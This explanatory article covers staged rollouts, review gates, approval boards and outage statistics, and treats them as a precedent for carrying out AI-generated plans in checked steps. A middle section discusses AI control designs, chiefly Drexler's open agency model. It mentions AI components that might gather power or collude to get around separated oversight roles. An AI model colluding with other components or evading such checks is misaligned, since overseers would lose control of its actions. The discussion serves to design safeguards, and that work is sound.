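# Staged rollouts and change management in software operations as a precedent for executing AI-generated plans

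## How do software teams check a change before and after release?

Change management in software operations is the work of deciding whether to change a live system, making the change, and checking that nothing broke. Companies that run search engines, online shops, banks and cloud platforms change their systems constantly while customers are using them, so they cannot stop the service to rebuild and test it. Instead, they check changes both before release and as they spread. The best-known check during release is the *staged rollout*, in which a company releases a change to successively larger groups of machines or users, checking it before each expansion.

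A *change* here is any deliberate alteration to a running service's code, configuration, data, permissions or infrastructure. A *gate* is a point where a change must pass a check by people or software before it proceeds. One small change can illustrate most of the gates.

Suppose an online shop refuses further logins from an internet address after twenty wrong passwords in an hour. To slow down thieves who try long lists of stolen passwords, the security team proposes lowering the limit to five. This changes one number in one file. That number is *configuration*, meaning settings and data files that alter how installed software behaves without replacing it. *Code* is the program itself, here the routine that counts wrong passwords and refuses further logins.

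Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, described the company's release process in a 2020 article that AWS (2021) reprinted for the US standards agency NIST. New code goes through a *pipeline*, a chain of automated steps that carries a change from an engineer's files to the live servers. A change to a limit, even if it alters only one number, goes through a separate pipeline with the same safeguards, because a bad setting can hurt customers just as a bad program can.

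### The gates before release

Teams first check a change with automated tests. Engineers run some of these before asking for a review, and the pipeline runs the rest afterwards. Unit tests run pieces of the program against simulated versions of everything around them, while integration tests run the whole service in a rehearsal environment, through the interfaces that customers use. For the login limit, a test would send five wrong passwords and check that the shop refuses the sixth attempt, then send four and check that the right password still works. AWS teams make their last rehearsal environment resemble *production*, the live system, as closely as they can. They give it the same alarms and run it in more than one part of the world.

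The change then goes to peer review. At AWS, another member of the team must approve every change, and the pipeline blocks anything unreviewed. Reviewers judge whether the change is correct and whether the team can release it safely, including whether existing alarms would catch a failure and whether the team could easily undo the change. In a fully automated pipeline, this is the last human approval. A good reviewer of the login limit might think of an office where three hundred people share one internet address. Five mistyped passwords among them on a Monday morning would lock out everyone. The tests would not reveal this if every simulated customer had a separate address.

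Many companies add a *change advisory board*, a group outside the delivery team that approves or rejects proposed changes. Mojaloop's *Change management*, a guide for operators of an open-source payments platform, describes a process in which the person who wants a change submits a formal request and attends the board's meeting to answer questions. One person then makes the change and another validates it. Companies use such processes partly because regulators commonly require *segregation of duties*, which means someone other than the author must approve a change. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, argues in *Streamlining change approval* that ordinary peer review can meet this requirement. It found no evidence that formal outside review is associated with a lower *change fail rate*, the share of changes that cause an incident or need urgent repair.

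The last check before release is a preview. In a *plan-then-apply* workflow, a tool lists the actions it would take and acts only after approval. The best-known example is Terraform, which engineers use to create and alter servers and networks. For the login limit, the list should contain one line, which replaces 20 with 5 in the login service's settings. If a second line appears, perhaps because the password-reset page reads the same file, the engineer learns of an effect that testing and review missed.

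### The gates during release

The *control plane*, which manages and configures the parts of the service that serve users, then sends the new limit to the servers. A control plane often has a connection to every server, so it could install the new limit everywhere within seconds, which the remaining gates are meant to prevent.

In a *canary release*, the team gives a change to a small share of machines or users and compares them with the rest before releasing it more widely. AWS starts with "one box", a single virtual machine or its equivalent, which typically serves at most a tenth of the requests in its area. This limits the *blast radius*, the number of users or systems a failed change can harm. If the new limit broke logins altogether, nine in ten customers in that area would be unaffected.

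Whether the comparison reveals a fault depends on statistics and on what the team chose to measure. Web servers report the outcome of each request as a numeric code. Codes in the 500s mean that the server failed, and codes in the 400s mean that it could not accept the request as sent. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running services, notes that teams can often leave the 400s out of the comparison, because customers often cause them by following broken links, and add a separate test for the failure they care about. A refused login normally returns a code in the 400s, so the locked-out office could be in the canary group without any change showing on the graphs, unless the team had added a separate test for refused logins.

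If the canary looks healthy, the change rolls out in waves. AWS had 24 regions when Liguori wrote, each divided into zones that are meant to fail independently. The first wave goes to a quiet region, one zone at a time, and the second goes to a busy region where customers are likely to use everything the change affects. In her example, later waves cover three regions, then up to twelve, then the rest. Within a region, a typical release replaces at most a third of the machines at once.

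The pipeline waits between stages because some damage shows up slowly. This wait is the *soak time* (Amazon's engineers call it "bake time").

| Point in the release | Typical minimum wait at AWS |
|---|---|
| After each one-box stage | 1 hour |
| After the first regional wave | 12 hours |
| After each later regional wave | 2 to 4 hours |

With these waits and some shorter ones inside each wave, a change typically takes four or five working days to reach every region. The longest wait comes early, when the team knows least about how the change behaves. Besides waiting a set number of hours, the pipeline can wait for a set number of events, such as at least a hundred requests of a particular kind. That suits the login limit, which is tested only when someone mistypes a password five times.

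Monitoring software checks each release, usually without anyone watching. It compares error rates, response times and machine load with fixed thresholds. If an alarm goes off during the release or the soak time, the pipeline performs a *rollback*, returning the service to its earlier version or state, often before the engineer on call can respond. An alarm on any one of a team's services rolls back all the releases the team has in progress in that region. The pipeline also holds back new releases while an alarm is active, and teams block releases at night, on weekends and in many cases on Fridays, when help is slower to arrive. For an urgent security fix, teams shorten the waits under the scrutiny of senior engineers, but the change still goes through the same steps.

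Rolling back the login limit means setting it back to twenty, which is about as easy as a rollback gets. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* treats a release as a move between two states and warns that the move can fail in either direction, even when the software works well in both states. Rolling back the limit also doesn't recover the sale if a customer gave up and bought elsewhere.

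The new login limit can also cause a failure when the change itself contains no mistake. Suppose that a year ago a programmer made an error in the page that tells visitors they have tried too often, and the page crashes the server for anyone whose browser is set to Portuguese. Almost nobody saw the page while the limit was twenty. The error was a *latent defect*, a fault that does nothing until a particular condition occurs. The new limit is the *trigger*, the event that makes a latent defect cause a failure, because it sends thousands of people to the page. The reviewer had no reason to read the page's code, because nobody had proposed to change it. A rollback would stop the crashes but leave the defect in place, so the *postmortem*, the operator's written account of an incident, its causes and the planned repairs, has to cover both the defect and the trigger.

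### Prediction and detection

Tests, peer review, board approval and the preview are all used to predict harm before a change is executed. Each relies on a representation of the service, such as a rehearsal copy, a reviewer's memory or a tool's record of what exists. When these checks stop a bad change, it doesn't affect customers. But they can only be as good as the representation, and the engineers who run large services do not think it can ever be complete. The Amazon engineer Marc Brooker (2022) calls the real world "more complex and weirder than even the most ambitious testing program". Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, reported that Google's reliability engineers had seen so many outages from new releases that they now assume any release may contain a bug.

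Canary releases, waves and alarms detect harm during execution. They can catch faults that nobody imagined, as long as the team measures something that changes when the fault occurs. However, somebody has to encounter the fault first. These methods also help only if the harm appears within the soak time and the team can then stop or reverse the change. A team could miss the problem with the shared office address before release if nobody thinks of it, and during release if nobody counts refused logins.

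### Where the practices came from

The boards come from IT service management, which means running computing as a service to the rest of an organisation. Its standard text is ITIL, a library of guidance that a British government agency began publishing in the late 1980s. Large companies took the formal request for change and the advisory board from ITIL.

The pipeline is part of continuous delivery, which Jez Humble and David Farley set out in a 2011 book of that name. They advise automating every step to production and releasing small changes often, because small changes are easier to understand and undo. Amazon adopted this approach gradually; its developers used to spend hours or days guiding each release through by hand. Google began treating operations as an engineering problem more than two decades ago and called the approach site reliability engineering (SRE). Its books on SRE spread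 the use of canary releases and written postmortems.

Previews became common as teams began defining infrastructure in code. With tools such as Puppet (2005) and Terraform (2014), engineers describe the servers and networks they want in text files, and the tool makes the real ones match. These files can go through tests and peer review like any program.

The advisory board relies on careful judgement before release, whereas continuous delivery and SRE rely more on making small changes that teams can reverse quickly.

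### Why AI researchers look at this record

AI systems now write and make many software changes. In *AI in SRE*, a white paper from Google, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe organisations that aim to increase their output up to fourfold. They expect that, at that volume, people assigned to review changes line by line will end up approving them without really checking them. At Google, they have separated the AI that diagnoses a fault and proposes a repair from the software that carries out the repair. They also require every tool that an agent may use to offer a dry run, which shows what the tool would change before it changes anything.

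The other reason is more general. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) argue that capable models remain hard to deploy in real institutions because an open task does not come with a way to check the result, whereas a closed task, such as a puzzle, largely does. They propose turning a person's loosely stated purpose into documents that others can inspect and that the AI must then follow. An approved plan is one such document, and software operators have long experience of approving plans for systems they cannot fully check.

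The fullest account of how such plans might work is an older proposal, the *open agency* model of Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford. People supply the goal as a prompt, and several generative models produce competing plans. Most of these are discarded, and independent critics compare the rest. Separate task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in increments, within schedules and budgets, while other systems monitor the results and guide revisions. Drexler proposed the model in opposition to the picture of a single powerful AI that forms its own goals, plans in private and acts on the result.

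In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler (2025) reduces this to four jobs: proposing plans, choosing them, executing them and overseeing them. Humans choose the plans, with help from AI advisers that compete to find problems. Overseeing means tracking budgets, milestones and legal compliance and reporting to humans, who can have the plan updated.

The framework describes roles, and Drexler says explicitly that one very capable model could fill any or all of them. Separating the roles is supposed to provide the safety. The planner has to output its plan in a form that other components can act on, so the plan cannot stay hidden inside one system, and a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. Bounded tasks give an executor less reason to gather power. Imperfectly aligned components (ones that do not reliably pursue what their users want) then do less damage, because no single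 component controls the whole process.

Drexler argues that collusion among the components gets harder as they become more numerous and varied, with opposed objectives and few channels between them, and that designers have ordinary engineering reasons to build systems that way. He recommends the arrangement for tasks like building a factory or developing a drug, which require many skills coordinated over a long time, but not for driving a car, which needs fast decisions by one agent.

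In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler takes human institutions as his precedent, pointing out that spacecraft reached the Moon although no one person understood the whole project. Software operations offer a narrower precedent, with the advantage that operators check and release changes many times a day and publish accounts of their failures.

| Software operations | AI-generated plan | Drexler's role |
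|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | Plan | Proposing |
| Reviewer | Evaluator | Choosing |
| Deployment system | Executor | Executing |
| Stage of a rollout | Checkpoint | Overseeing |

An *executor* here is the person, program or AI agent that carries out an approved plan. *Gated execution* means carrying out such a plan in bounded steps, each of which must pass a check before the next begins. The term covers both the staged rollout of the login limit across 24 regions and the work of an AI agent that must stop and report after each stage of building a factory.

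## How many outages do changes cause?

The usual answer is roughly 70%. That figure comes from *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Google's first book on SRE, where the founder of the company's SRE team attributes that share of outages to "changes in a live system". The chapter gives no sample, dates or method for the figure. It also uses "change" loosely, and elsewhere its examples of changes that cause outages are a new configuration, a new feature and a new type of user traffic. If customers suddenly start uploading much longer videos, the load on a service changes without anyone proposing it, so no reviewer could have rejected the change.

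Studies that do describe their data attribute from about a third to about two-thirds of outages to changes. The shares differ because the researchers had different records and, more importantly, counted different things.

### Google's own records

For *Evolve or Die* (2016), Govindan, Minei and colleagues read all 103 post-mortems that Google had written over two years about large failures in the networks inside its data centres and in two worldwide networks that link the data centres to users and to each other. In nearly 70 of the 103 cases, the piece of the network that failed was undergoing a *management operation*, meaning planned work such as installing new control software, upgrading a router or replacing a part.

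That is about two-thirds. In a later talk, *Thrive, Not Just Survive*, Govindan (2023) put the figure at 70% of failures "during management operations". "During" is a weaker claim than "due to", and the 2016 paper notes that the operation was not always the cause. The researchers also sorted the same failures by whether the fault lay in the equipment that forwards data, the control software that decides where the data goes, or the management work itself. The failures split fairly evenly among the three, so although about two-thirds coincided with a change, the researchers blamed the change itself for roughly a third.

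Even so, chance alone would rarely put an operation and a failure in the same place at the same time, because Google scheduled 58 of these operations in a typical week across a worldwide network. In one case, engineers were moving a bundle of long-distance links from one router to another. For a short while, the list of links disagreed with the routing information, and the mismatch triggered a bug in the program that models the network. Another program then wrongly treated one of the two worldwide networks as failed and moved that network's traffic in several cities onto the other, which couldn't carry it all. Govindan and colleagues reasonably class this as a failure of the control software, but the upgrade triggered it.

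The sample also leaves out repeats, because Google doesn't write a new post-mortem when an old failure recurs. A routine upgrade that failed ten times in the same way would appear once among the 103, so the two-thirds is a share of the *kinds* of large failure that Google's networks had, rather than of all their failures.

A later Google paper, *CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024), gives a somewhat lower figure for a narrower set of systems. It attributes at least 58% of outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018 to management operations.

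### Public reports and Microsoft's records

The main study of public reports gives a much lower share. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) searched the web for news of outages from 2009 to 2015 at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Facebook and Netflix. They found 597 unplanned outages in 1,247 news stories and post-mortems, and tagged each outage with every cause explicitly named in the reports.

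Of the outages, 355 had no reported cause. Among the other 242, upgrades were the most common cause, with 54 outages, followed by network failures (52), software bugs (51) and configuration (34). The paper's percentages, 16% for upgrades, 15% for bugs and 10% for configuration, are shares of all 340 cause tags, because one outage could have several. As shares of the 242 outages with a reported cause, upgrades account for 22%, bugs for 21% and configuration for 14%.

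Seven outages have both the upgrade and configuration tags, so 81 outages, or a third of the explained ones, have at least one of the two. The share across all 597 outages could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 355 unexplained outages involved an upgrade or a configuration problem, to 73%, if all of them did. The public record is therefore too incomplete to confirm or refute Google's 70%.

Gunawi and colleagues tagged outages cautiously. When a report blamed "a configuration problem", they used only the configuration tag, although an operator might have typed the wrong setting or a bug might have corrupted the file. A corrupted file isn't a deliberate change, so the third of outages attributed to changes includes some that changes didn't cause. It also leaves out outages caused by faulty releases that companies described to the press only as bugs.

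In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2019) used internal records to study every high-severity incident at Microsoft's Azure cloud from March to September 2018 whose root cause was a software bug. There were 112, about 40% of all high-severity incidents in the period. Because the researchers left out incidents with other causes, their sample can't be used to calculate the share of incidents caused by changes. But some of the bugs look a lot like changes that went wrong.

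Of the 112, 21% were mismatches in data format. In three-fifths of those, one service had changed the messages it exchanged with others. For example, a service that used to return a "success" code and an empty list when a search found nothing started returning the code for "not found", which broke programs that relied on the old response. The study classifies this as a software bug, but the engineers on call that day would probably have attributed it to the release of a new version.

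The largest group of bugs in *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, at 31%, was in how programs handle errors and failures elsewhere in the system, for instance by ignoring an error report or overreacting to it. Error-handling code often doesn't run until another component fails, so many of these bugs were probably latent, and something other than a change may have triggered the incidents.

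*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang et al., 2021) examined 123 upgrade failures that users had reported in eight widely used *distributed systems*, which are programs that run across many machines. Because the sample contains only upgrade failures, it can't show how common they are among outages. The tools that the researchers built afterwards are more useful here, because they found problems that no study of past outages could have counted. A testing tool found 20 previously unknown upgrade failures in four of the systems, and an automatic checker found more than 800 mismatches in data format between versions that could make an upgrade fail.

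### Why the shares differ

The biggest difference is whether researchers sort outages by trigger or by underlying defect. Google's outage of 2 June 2019 shows how much this matters. According to Data Center Frontier's *Google Outage Sharpens Focus on Cloud Network Reliability*, Google said that a configuration change affected more servers than intended and the network became congested. Liu, Scott and colleagues report that the change was for a single job scheduler, a program that assigns work to machines. But one controller managed the software for several parts of the network that should have failed independently, and the change shut down that software in many zones.

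Liu, Scott and colleagues classify this outage by its trigger, which was a change. If it were classified by defect instead, the cause would be latent defects in the software and its design. Mytton, who sorted the public post-mortems of the three largest cloud providers from 2016 to mid-2019, gave it two labels, "misconfiguration" and "software bug". If a researcher had allowed only one label per outage, the choice of label would have determined whether this one counted towards the 70%.

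Mytton concluded that software bugs cause most cloud outages. He counted 19 bugs and 12 misconfigurations for Google Cloud, but his tally has no category for upgrades, so a faulty release would count as a bug.

Google's post-mortem template records the trigger and the root cause separately, so the same outages can be sorted by either. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to a later SRE book, gives the results for a sample of thousands of post-mortems from 2010 to 2017. A "push" here means sending something to live machines, and a "binary" is a program in the form that machines run.

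| Trigger | Share | Root cause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary push | 37% | Software | 41% |
| Configuration push | 31% | Development process failure | 20% |
| User behaviour change | 9% | Complex system behaviours | 17% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% | Deployment planning | 7% |
| Service provider change | 5% | Network failure | 3% |
| Performance decay | 5% | | |
| Capacity management | 5% | | |
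| Hardware | 2% | | |

The two kinds of push add up to 68%. This is the best support Google has published for the 70% figure, because the sample is large and the category is close to what most people mean by a change. Among the root causes, only deployment planning, at 7%, is clearly about how a team released something. A company can use the triggers to decide where to put its gates and the root causes to decide what to repair.

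The trigger column also shows that the share attributed to changes depends on what counts as a change. The share is 37% for new code alone, 68% with configuration added, and 77% with changes in user behaviour added too, as the chapter with the 70% figure seems to do. For gated execution, the count should include configuration, because somebody decides to alter it and a gate could stop them, but it should not include user behaviour.

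The remaining difference is between news reports and internal records. Outages make the news when many people notice them, so public samples lean towards famous services and miss short failures. Companies also choose which outages to explain publicly. When Mytton wrote, AWS's page of outage summaries listed only two major events since 2016 and left out at least one other, in Sydney, while Azure kept just 90 days of history online. Internal records are much more complete, but each set covers one company with its own tools and habits, so Google's 68% is not a reliable estimate for banks or hospitals.

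### The missing denominator

Engineers can't judge how risky the next change is from the share of outages that changes cause, even if that share is measured perfectly. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a year and has 20 outages, 14 of them from changes. Changes cause 70% of its outages, yet only about one change in 700 causes an outage. If the company buys better backup power and eliminates the other six outages, the share rises to 100%, although no change has become any riskier. If it improves its gates instead and halves the outages from changes, the share only falls to 54%.

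The number that describes the risk is the change fail rate, and to calculate it someone has to count all the changes, including the thousands that went fine. Outage studies start from outages, so they rarely have this count. (The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is an exception, having collected both numbers from financial firms.)

Govindan and colleagues warn against calculating a failure rate from their figures. The result would be slightly more than 1%, from nearly 70 failures in about 6,000 scheduled operations (58 a week for two years). The post-mortems leave out repeat failures, which makes this estimate too low. But the weekly count also leaves out some automated operations, which has the opposite effect, and some of the 70 failures happened during an operation without being caused by it. Nobody outside Google can tell whether the estimate is too high or too low overall.

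Liu, Scott and colleagues report how often operations happen in an average data-centre network at Google.

| Operation | Average frequency per network |
|---|---|
| Adding or removing capacity | Every 3.6 months |
| Upgrading switch software | Every 4 weeks |
| Upgrading controller software | Every 2 weeks |
| Repairing hardware | Every 35 minutes |

That is around 15,000 operations a year for each network, nearly all of them repairs. The paper gives outage numbers only relative to 2018, so the rate per operation still can't be calculated. A single average would also hide the large difference in risk between replacing one faulty cable and upgrading the software that directs a large part of the network's traffic, and there are hundreds of repairs for every upgrade.

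A high share also doesn't mean that companies should change their systems less. Govindan and colleagues found an operation in progress during two-thirds of the failures, but they still recommend changing the network continually in small steps, with better safeguards around each one. They report that Google's networks became more available even as they grew many times more complex.

Counting outages also gives a brief slowdown the same weight as a day-long outage. In Gunawi and colleagues' sample, natural disasters and power failures tended to cause the longest outages, and the median outage from an upgrade or a configuration problem was shorter. But a single failed change can do great damage. The June 2019 outage alone accounts for 73% of the total duration of incidents triggered by operations in Google's data-centre networks over five years.

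### Evidence on how well gates work

If a gate stops a bad change, there is no outage and usually no post-mortem. The outage record would therefore look the same whether the 14 outages in the example above came from 28 bad changes, of which gates stopped half, or from 1,400, of which gates stopped 99%.

Liu, Scott and colleagues describe one such near miss. Google keeps a model of how each of its networks should look, and automated systems alter the real networks to match. A bug changed the models for every data-centre network at once, and the automation started a huge number of operations to carry out the mistaken plan. Limits on the rate of change held nearly all of them back, and engineers got an alert about the unusual backlog. The few operations that went ahead caused no congestion, because Google's rules require moving traffic off equipment before altering it. Without the rate limits,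 this might have been one of the larger outages in the record. The researchers say they can't compile a full list of near misses because they have no precise definition of a near miss.

Effective checks can make a dangerous kind of change look safe. The Azure study found very few bugs from wrong entries in configuration files, although other studies found them to be common. Liu, Lu and colleagues think this is because Microsoft's tools catch most of them before release. Someone who saw only the incident numbers might decide that configuration needs less checking and remove the tools that kept the numbers low.

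Some changes avoid the gates. According to the Google chapter that contains the 70% figure, when an operations team adds launch reviews, developers tend to have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", or they divide up the product so that fewer features need a review. When one of these changes causes an outage, a table of causes won't show whether a gate failed to catch the problem or the change never went through one.

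Post-mortems can show how a particular bad change got through. Govindan and colleagues studied two years of failures in Google's networks. When that period began, the network teams already had regression tests, canary releases and a written risk assessment for each operation. In one failure, engineers planned to rework the power supply of a data-centre network over more than 30 hours, switching off 30% of the switches at a time. The assessment predicted a 30% loss of capacity and rated the work as safe. The network actually lost more than half its capacity because of how the power and the network were laid out. Google later replaced such estimates with an automated tool.

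The public reports also repeatedly describe failures of testing. Gunawi and colleagues found upgrades that had passed their tests but broke something once deployed to the full service. Google wrote that in a 2015 failure of its Drive storage service, new code "behaved differently in widespread use than it had during testing". Replacing the human executor with a script didn't always help either. At Dropbox in 2014, a faulty upgrade script reinstalled machines that were in use and held live data. These cases are a good guide to how gates fail, but not to how often, because nobody recorded the upgrades that the same tests had stopped.

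The best evidence on how often gates succeed comes from CAPA, the system that Liu, Scott and colleagues describe. CAPA is a layer of software between Google's automated workflows and its data-centre networks, and all management operations have to go through it. It limits how many operations can run at once, monitors the health of the network, and blocks most work on equipment that is still carrying traffic. The researchers counted an incident whenever an operation caused a network to lose at least 5% of its test messages for five minutes or more. They then divided the number of incidents by the number of switches Google had. This is a rough substitute for dividing by the number of operations, which is missing but grows with the number of switches.

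| Relative to 2018, adjusted for number of switches | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 1.00 | 2.36 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Total duration | 1.00 | 5.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Incidents fell by 73% between 2018 and 2022, and their total duration fell by 82%. It's hard to be sure how much of this was due to CAPA, because Google added CAPA's features gradually over several years, leaving no clear before and after to compare. Google couldn't run a randomised trial either, because customers would not accept having protections switched off, and severe outages are so rare and uneven that a trial would take years. The researchers credit CAPA with most of the improvement because it was Google's main investment in reliability and the only one aimed at faulty operations. That seems plausible, since the lower level lasted for three years, but it is a judgement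 about many gates taken together at one company.

The researchers also reviewed the outages that operations had caused from 2018 to 2022 to see which parts of CAPA had helped or would have helped. At least one part applied in 84% of them. Rate limits combined with monitoring and automatic stops applied in 74%, and the check that enough network capacity remained applied in 47%. These figures probably overstate CAPA's benefit, because the people who built the system made these judgments and Google had added some of its features in response to outages like these.

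CAPA also has gaps that adjusting its limits would not close. In one outage, workers adding capacity unplugged cables that were still carrying traffic. In another, the procedure for moving traffic away before an operation had a bug, and the network lost data for seven minutes.

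## Do approval boards make changes safer?

Nobody has shown that approval boards make changes safer. Large surveys of software teams found no link between approval boards and the change fail rate, and a UK regulator found that boards at financial firms approved more than nine in ten of the major changes they reviewed. These results don't prove that boards are useless, though critics often cite them as proof. The surveys measured failed changes poorly, and a good board would also approve most changes.

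### How a board works

The company gives each formal request a risk class, which determines the request's approval route. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, defines the usual classes in the glossary to *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). The examples here come from the online shop's login system.

| Class | Meaning | Route | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
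| Standard | Common and low-risk, with a set procedure | Authorised in advance | Blocking one more internet address |
| Normal | Everything without a special route | The complete process | Lowering the login limit from 20 to 5 |
| Major | High risk or high impact | Usually managers and the board | Replacing the login system |
| Emergency | Needed as soon as possible | A shortened process | Lowering the limit during an attack |

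In *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, Yates describes a typical meeting in which people from across the organisation review a long list of changes from the past week, although each change may concern only one or two of them. For every change, they ask whether it will cause downtime and whether there is a plan for undoing it. A change that took an hour to write can wait a week for this review. Yates is a consultant writing on the website of a company that sells deployment software, so this is probably a fair picture of a bad board rather than an average one.

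Approval can also require a lot of paperwork. Gus Paul, a manager at Morgan Stanley, reported that one engineer at the bank counted 81 steps to create and approve the documents for a single line of code. The story appears in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, an article co-written by the head of a company whose product tracks software changes.

Companies often say that regulators require approval boards. The security standard for payment cards and the risk framework that US federal agencies use both include segregation of duties, which aims to stop any one person from controlling a change from end to end. Many auditors take this to mean that anyone who writes code must not be able to release it. But Puppet, which sells automation tools, says in its *2020 State of DevOps Report* that peer review can often satisfy the rules if the firm also has automated deployment,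 good logs and access controls.

### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018). It found that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board took longer to deliver changes, released less often and restored service more slowly after a failure. External approval was not correlated with the change fail rate, and the book calls it "worse than having no change approval process at all".

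One recommended approach for every kind of change is peer review within the team, combined with a pipeline that detects and rejects bad changes. The pipeline can also enforce limits that a reviewer can't waive. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* gives the example of a check that blocks any change, even a peer-reviewed one, if it would raise computing or storage costs beyond a set amount.

The book draws on four annual surveys, from 2014 to 2017, with more than 23,000 responses from over 2,000 organisations. Forsgren and colleagues sent invitations to their mailing lists, posted them on social media, and asked readers to pass them on. They especially sought people who already knew about DevOps, the movement to bring software development and operations together through automation and frequent small releases. Most questions asked people how strongly they agreed with a statement about their workplace.

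A much less discussed finding from *Accelerate* is that requiring approval only for high-risk changes was not correlated with delivery performance, according to *Book Thoughts and Notes Accelerate*, a reader's summary. So the argument that approval boards slow delivery applies mainly to companies that send every change to outside approvers.

### Why "no correlation" is weak evidence

The surveys compared different organisations at one point in time. They did not follow a company before and after it set up a board, so they can't separate the effect of the board from the effect of whatever led the company to set one up.

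A survey can miss the benefit of approval boards if companies with riskier changes are more likely to have them. Suppose a bank's changes are so tangled that 10% would fail without a board, and its board stops half of those failures. A photo-sharing company has simpler software and no board, and 5% of its changes fail. A survey would find the same change fail rate at both companies and no correlation with boards. This selection is likely, because some companies create boards after a run of failed releases, as Yates notes, and others because a regulator is watching them. In the 2020 survey, Puppet found that larger companies had more formal approvals and less success with their changes, but size could explain both.

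The measure of failure was a bigger problem. In the first of the four surveys, described in Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, the change fail rate did not correlate strongly with *any* specific practice. Automated testing and version control (keeping a complete record of every change to the files) did no better than boards on this measure. Few engineers would conclude that testing doesn't prevent failures, and a survey question that missed the benefit of testing would probably also miss any benefit from boards.

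The researchers dropped the change fail rate from their 2014 definition of "IT performance" because it didn't move with their other measures. That left three measures: how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failure. When they reported that external approval lowered IT performance, the score therefore didn't include how often changes failed. A board that meets once a week is bound to lower that score, since waiting for the meeting is part of the time a change takes. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, notes that the change fail rate "consistently behaved like an outlier", and that in 2024 DORA added a second measure of instability, the share of releases that are unplanned responses to problems in production.

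The answers are also people's own estimates. Martin Fowler, a software engineer who wrote the foreword to *Accelerate* and broadly supports its conclusions, cautions that the surveys capture subjective perceptions and may not represent the wider industry. Toby Weston, who helped run a DORA survey at Deutsche Bank, worried that experienced teams might judge themselves more harshly than beginners. In Puppet's survey, the companies with the most approvals and the most automation rated their own process highest, despite low success with changes, while the companies with the best success rated theirs lower. Puppet suggests this is because a team that makes 500 changes a week and fails at 1% of them still has an incident every working day. If estimates of failure are this noisy, they could easily hide a real difference between companies with and without boards.

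### What DORA's later reports add

The 2019 report gives separate results for formal and lightweight approval. Respondents whose organisations required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest-performing group. Those who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the highest-performing group. The second result suggests that explaining the board's rules properly would be an easier improvement than abolishing the board.

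DORA also found support for the idea that approval boards could cause harm by making releases larger. Changes pile up while they wait for approval, so the team releases more of them at once, and a large release can do more damage than a small one.

DORA concludes that companies that respond to failures by adding approvals will make things worse. By itself, that effect should give companies with boards higher change fail rates, but the earlier surveys found no correlation. Large batches may do less harm than DORA thinks, or boards may stop enough bad changes to offset that harm. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

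Puppet's 2020 survey gives a much starker result, but it is largely circular. Companies with many formal approvals were nine times as likely to have an inefficient process, and the survey scored a process as efficient partly for requiring only one approval and a wait of less than two weeks.

### Records from UK financial firms

Fowler wanted other researchers to check the *Accelerate* results with different methods. The FCA came closest to doing this, because it used firms' own records of changes and incidents. It collected 18 operational measures from each of 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers) and complete logs from four more. Together, these firms made over a million changes in 2019.

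| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

The review reports 13,767 incidents caused by changes in its main text and nearly 20,000 in an annex. The smaller total probably covers only the 23 firms. About 1,930 of those incidents (14%) affected customers, and the reported average of 80 such incidents per firm implies about 24 firms. The larger total would then include the four firms that supplied full logs. The percentages are good enough for comparing types of change, but not for fine distinctions.

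Changes caused 24% of the incidents that firms classed as high severity, but only 7.4% of those that affected customers. Both figures are far below the 68% of outages that Google traced to releases of code or configuration. Labelling may explain part of the gap. The FCA's glossary lists "change management", "software" and "human error" as separate root causes, so a firm could file a faulty release under any of the three.

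Emergency changes skip some of the usual scrutiny and yet led to slightly fewer recorded incidents, though the difference may come from record-keeping rather than lighter scrutiny. The FCA explains that an emergency change often responds to an incident that is already open, so staff may not record a new one if the repair goes wrong.

Major changes get the most scrutiny and fail more than twice as often as other changes. Firms send them to a board because they are dangerous, so their higher failure rate doesn't count against boards. Participants in the FCA's workshops attributed the failures to the changes' complexity and the difficulty of splitting them up. But major changes caused only 2,600 incidents, so even a perfect board that saw only major changes would have prevented at most 19% of all incidents, though these may have included the worst ones.

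The FCA's review partly supports DevOps, and opponents of boards cite it as an endorsement. Firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had more success. But firms that described more of their work as DevOps had a slightly higher failure rate, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Firms whose governance arrangements had lasted more than a year did better than those with newer ones. The FCA did not report a comparison between firms with boards and firms without them.

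### What a 90% approval rate shows

The FCA found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected nothing all year. It suggested that many boards act as "flight control" rather than as a real check. Yates uses the harsher term "rubber-stamping".

The approval rate doesn't prove this. If 4% of major changes are going to fail, a board with perfect judgement would approve the other 96%. The boards in the review were not perfect, since 3.8% of the major changes that went ahead caused incidents. But that rate covers only changes that firms made, and nobody knows how many of the rejected ones would have failed.

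Suppose a board considers 1,000 major changes and approves 900, of which 34 (3.8%) cause incidents. The value of its decisions depends entirely on what would have happened if the 100 rejected changes had gone ahead.

| How the board rejects | Rejected changes that would have failed | Approved changes that fail | Share of bad changes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bad changes | 100 | 34 | 75% |
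| At random | 4 | 34 | 10% |
| Only good changes | 0 | 34 | 0% |

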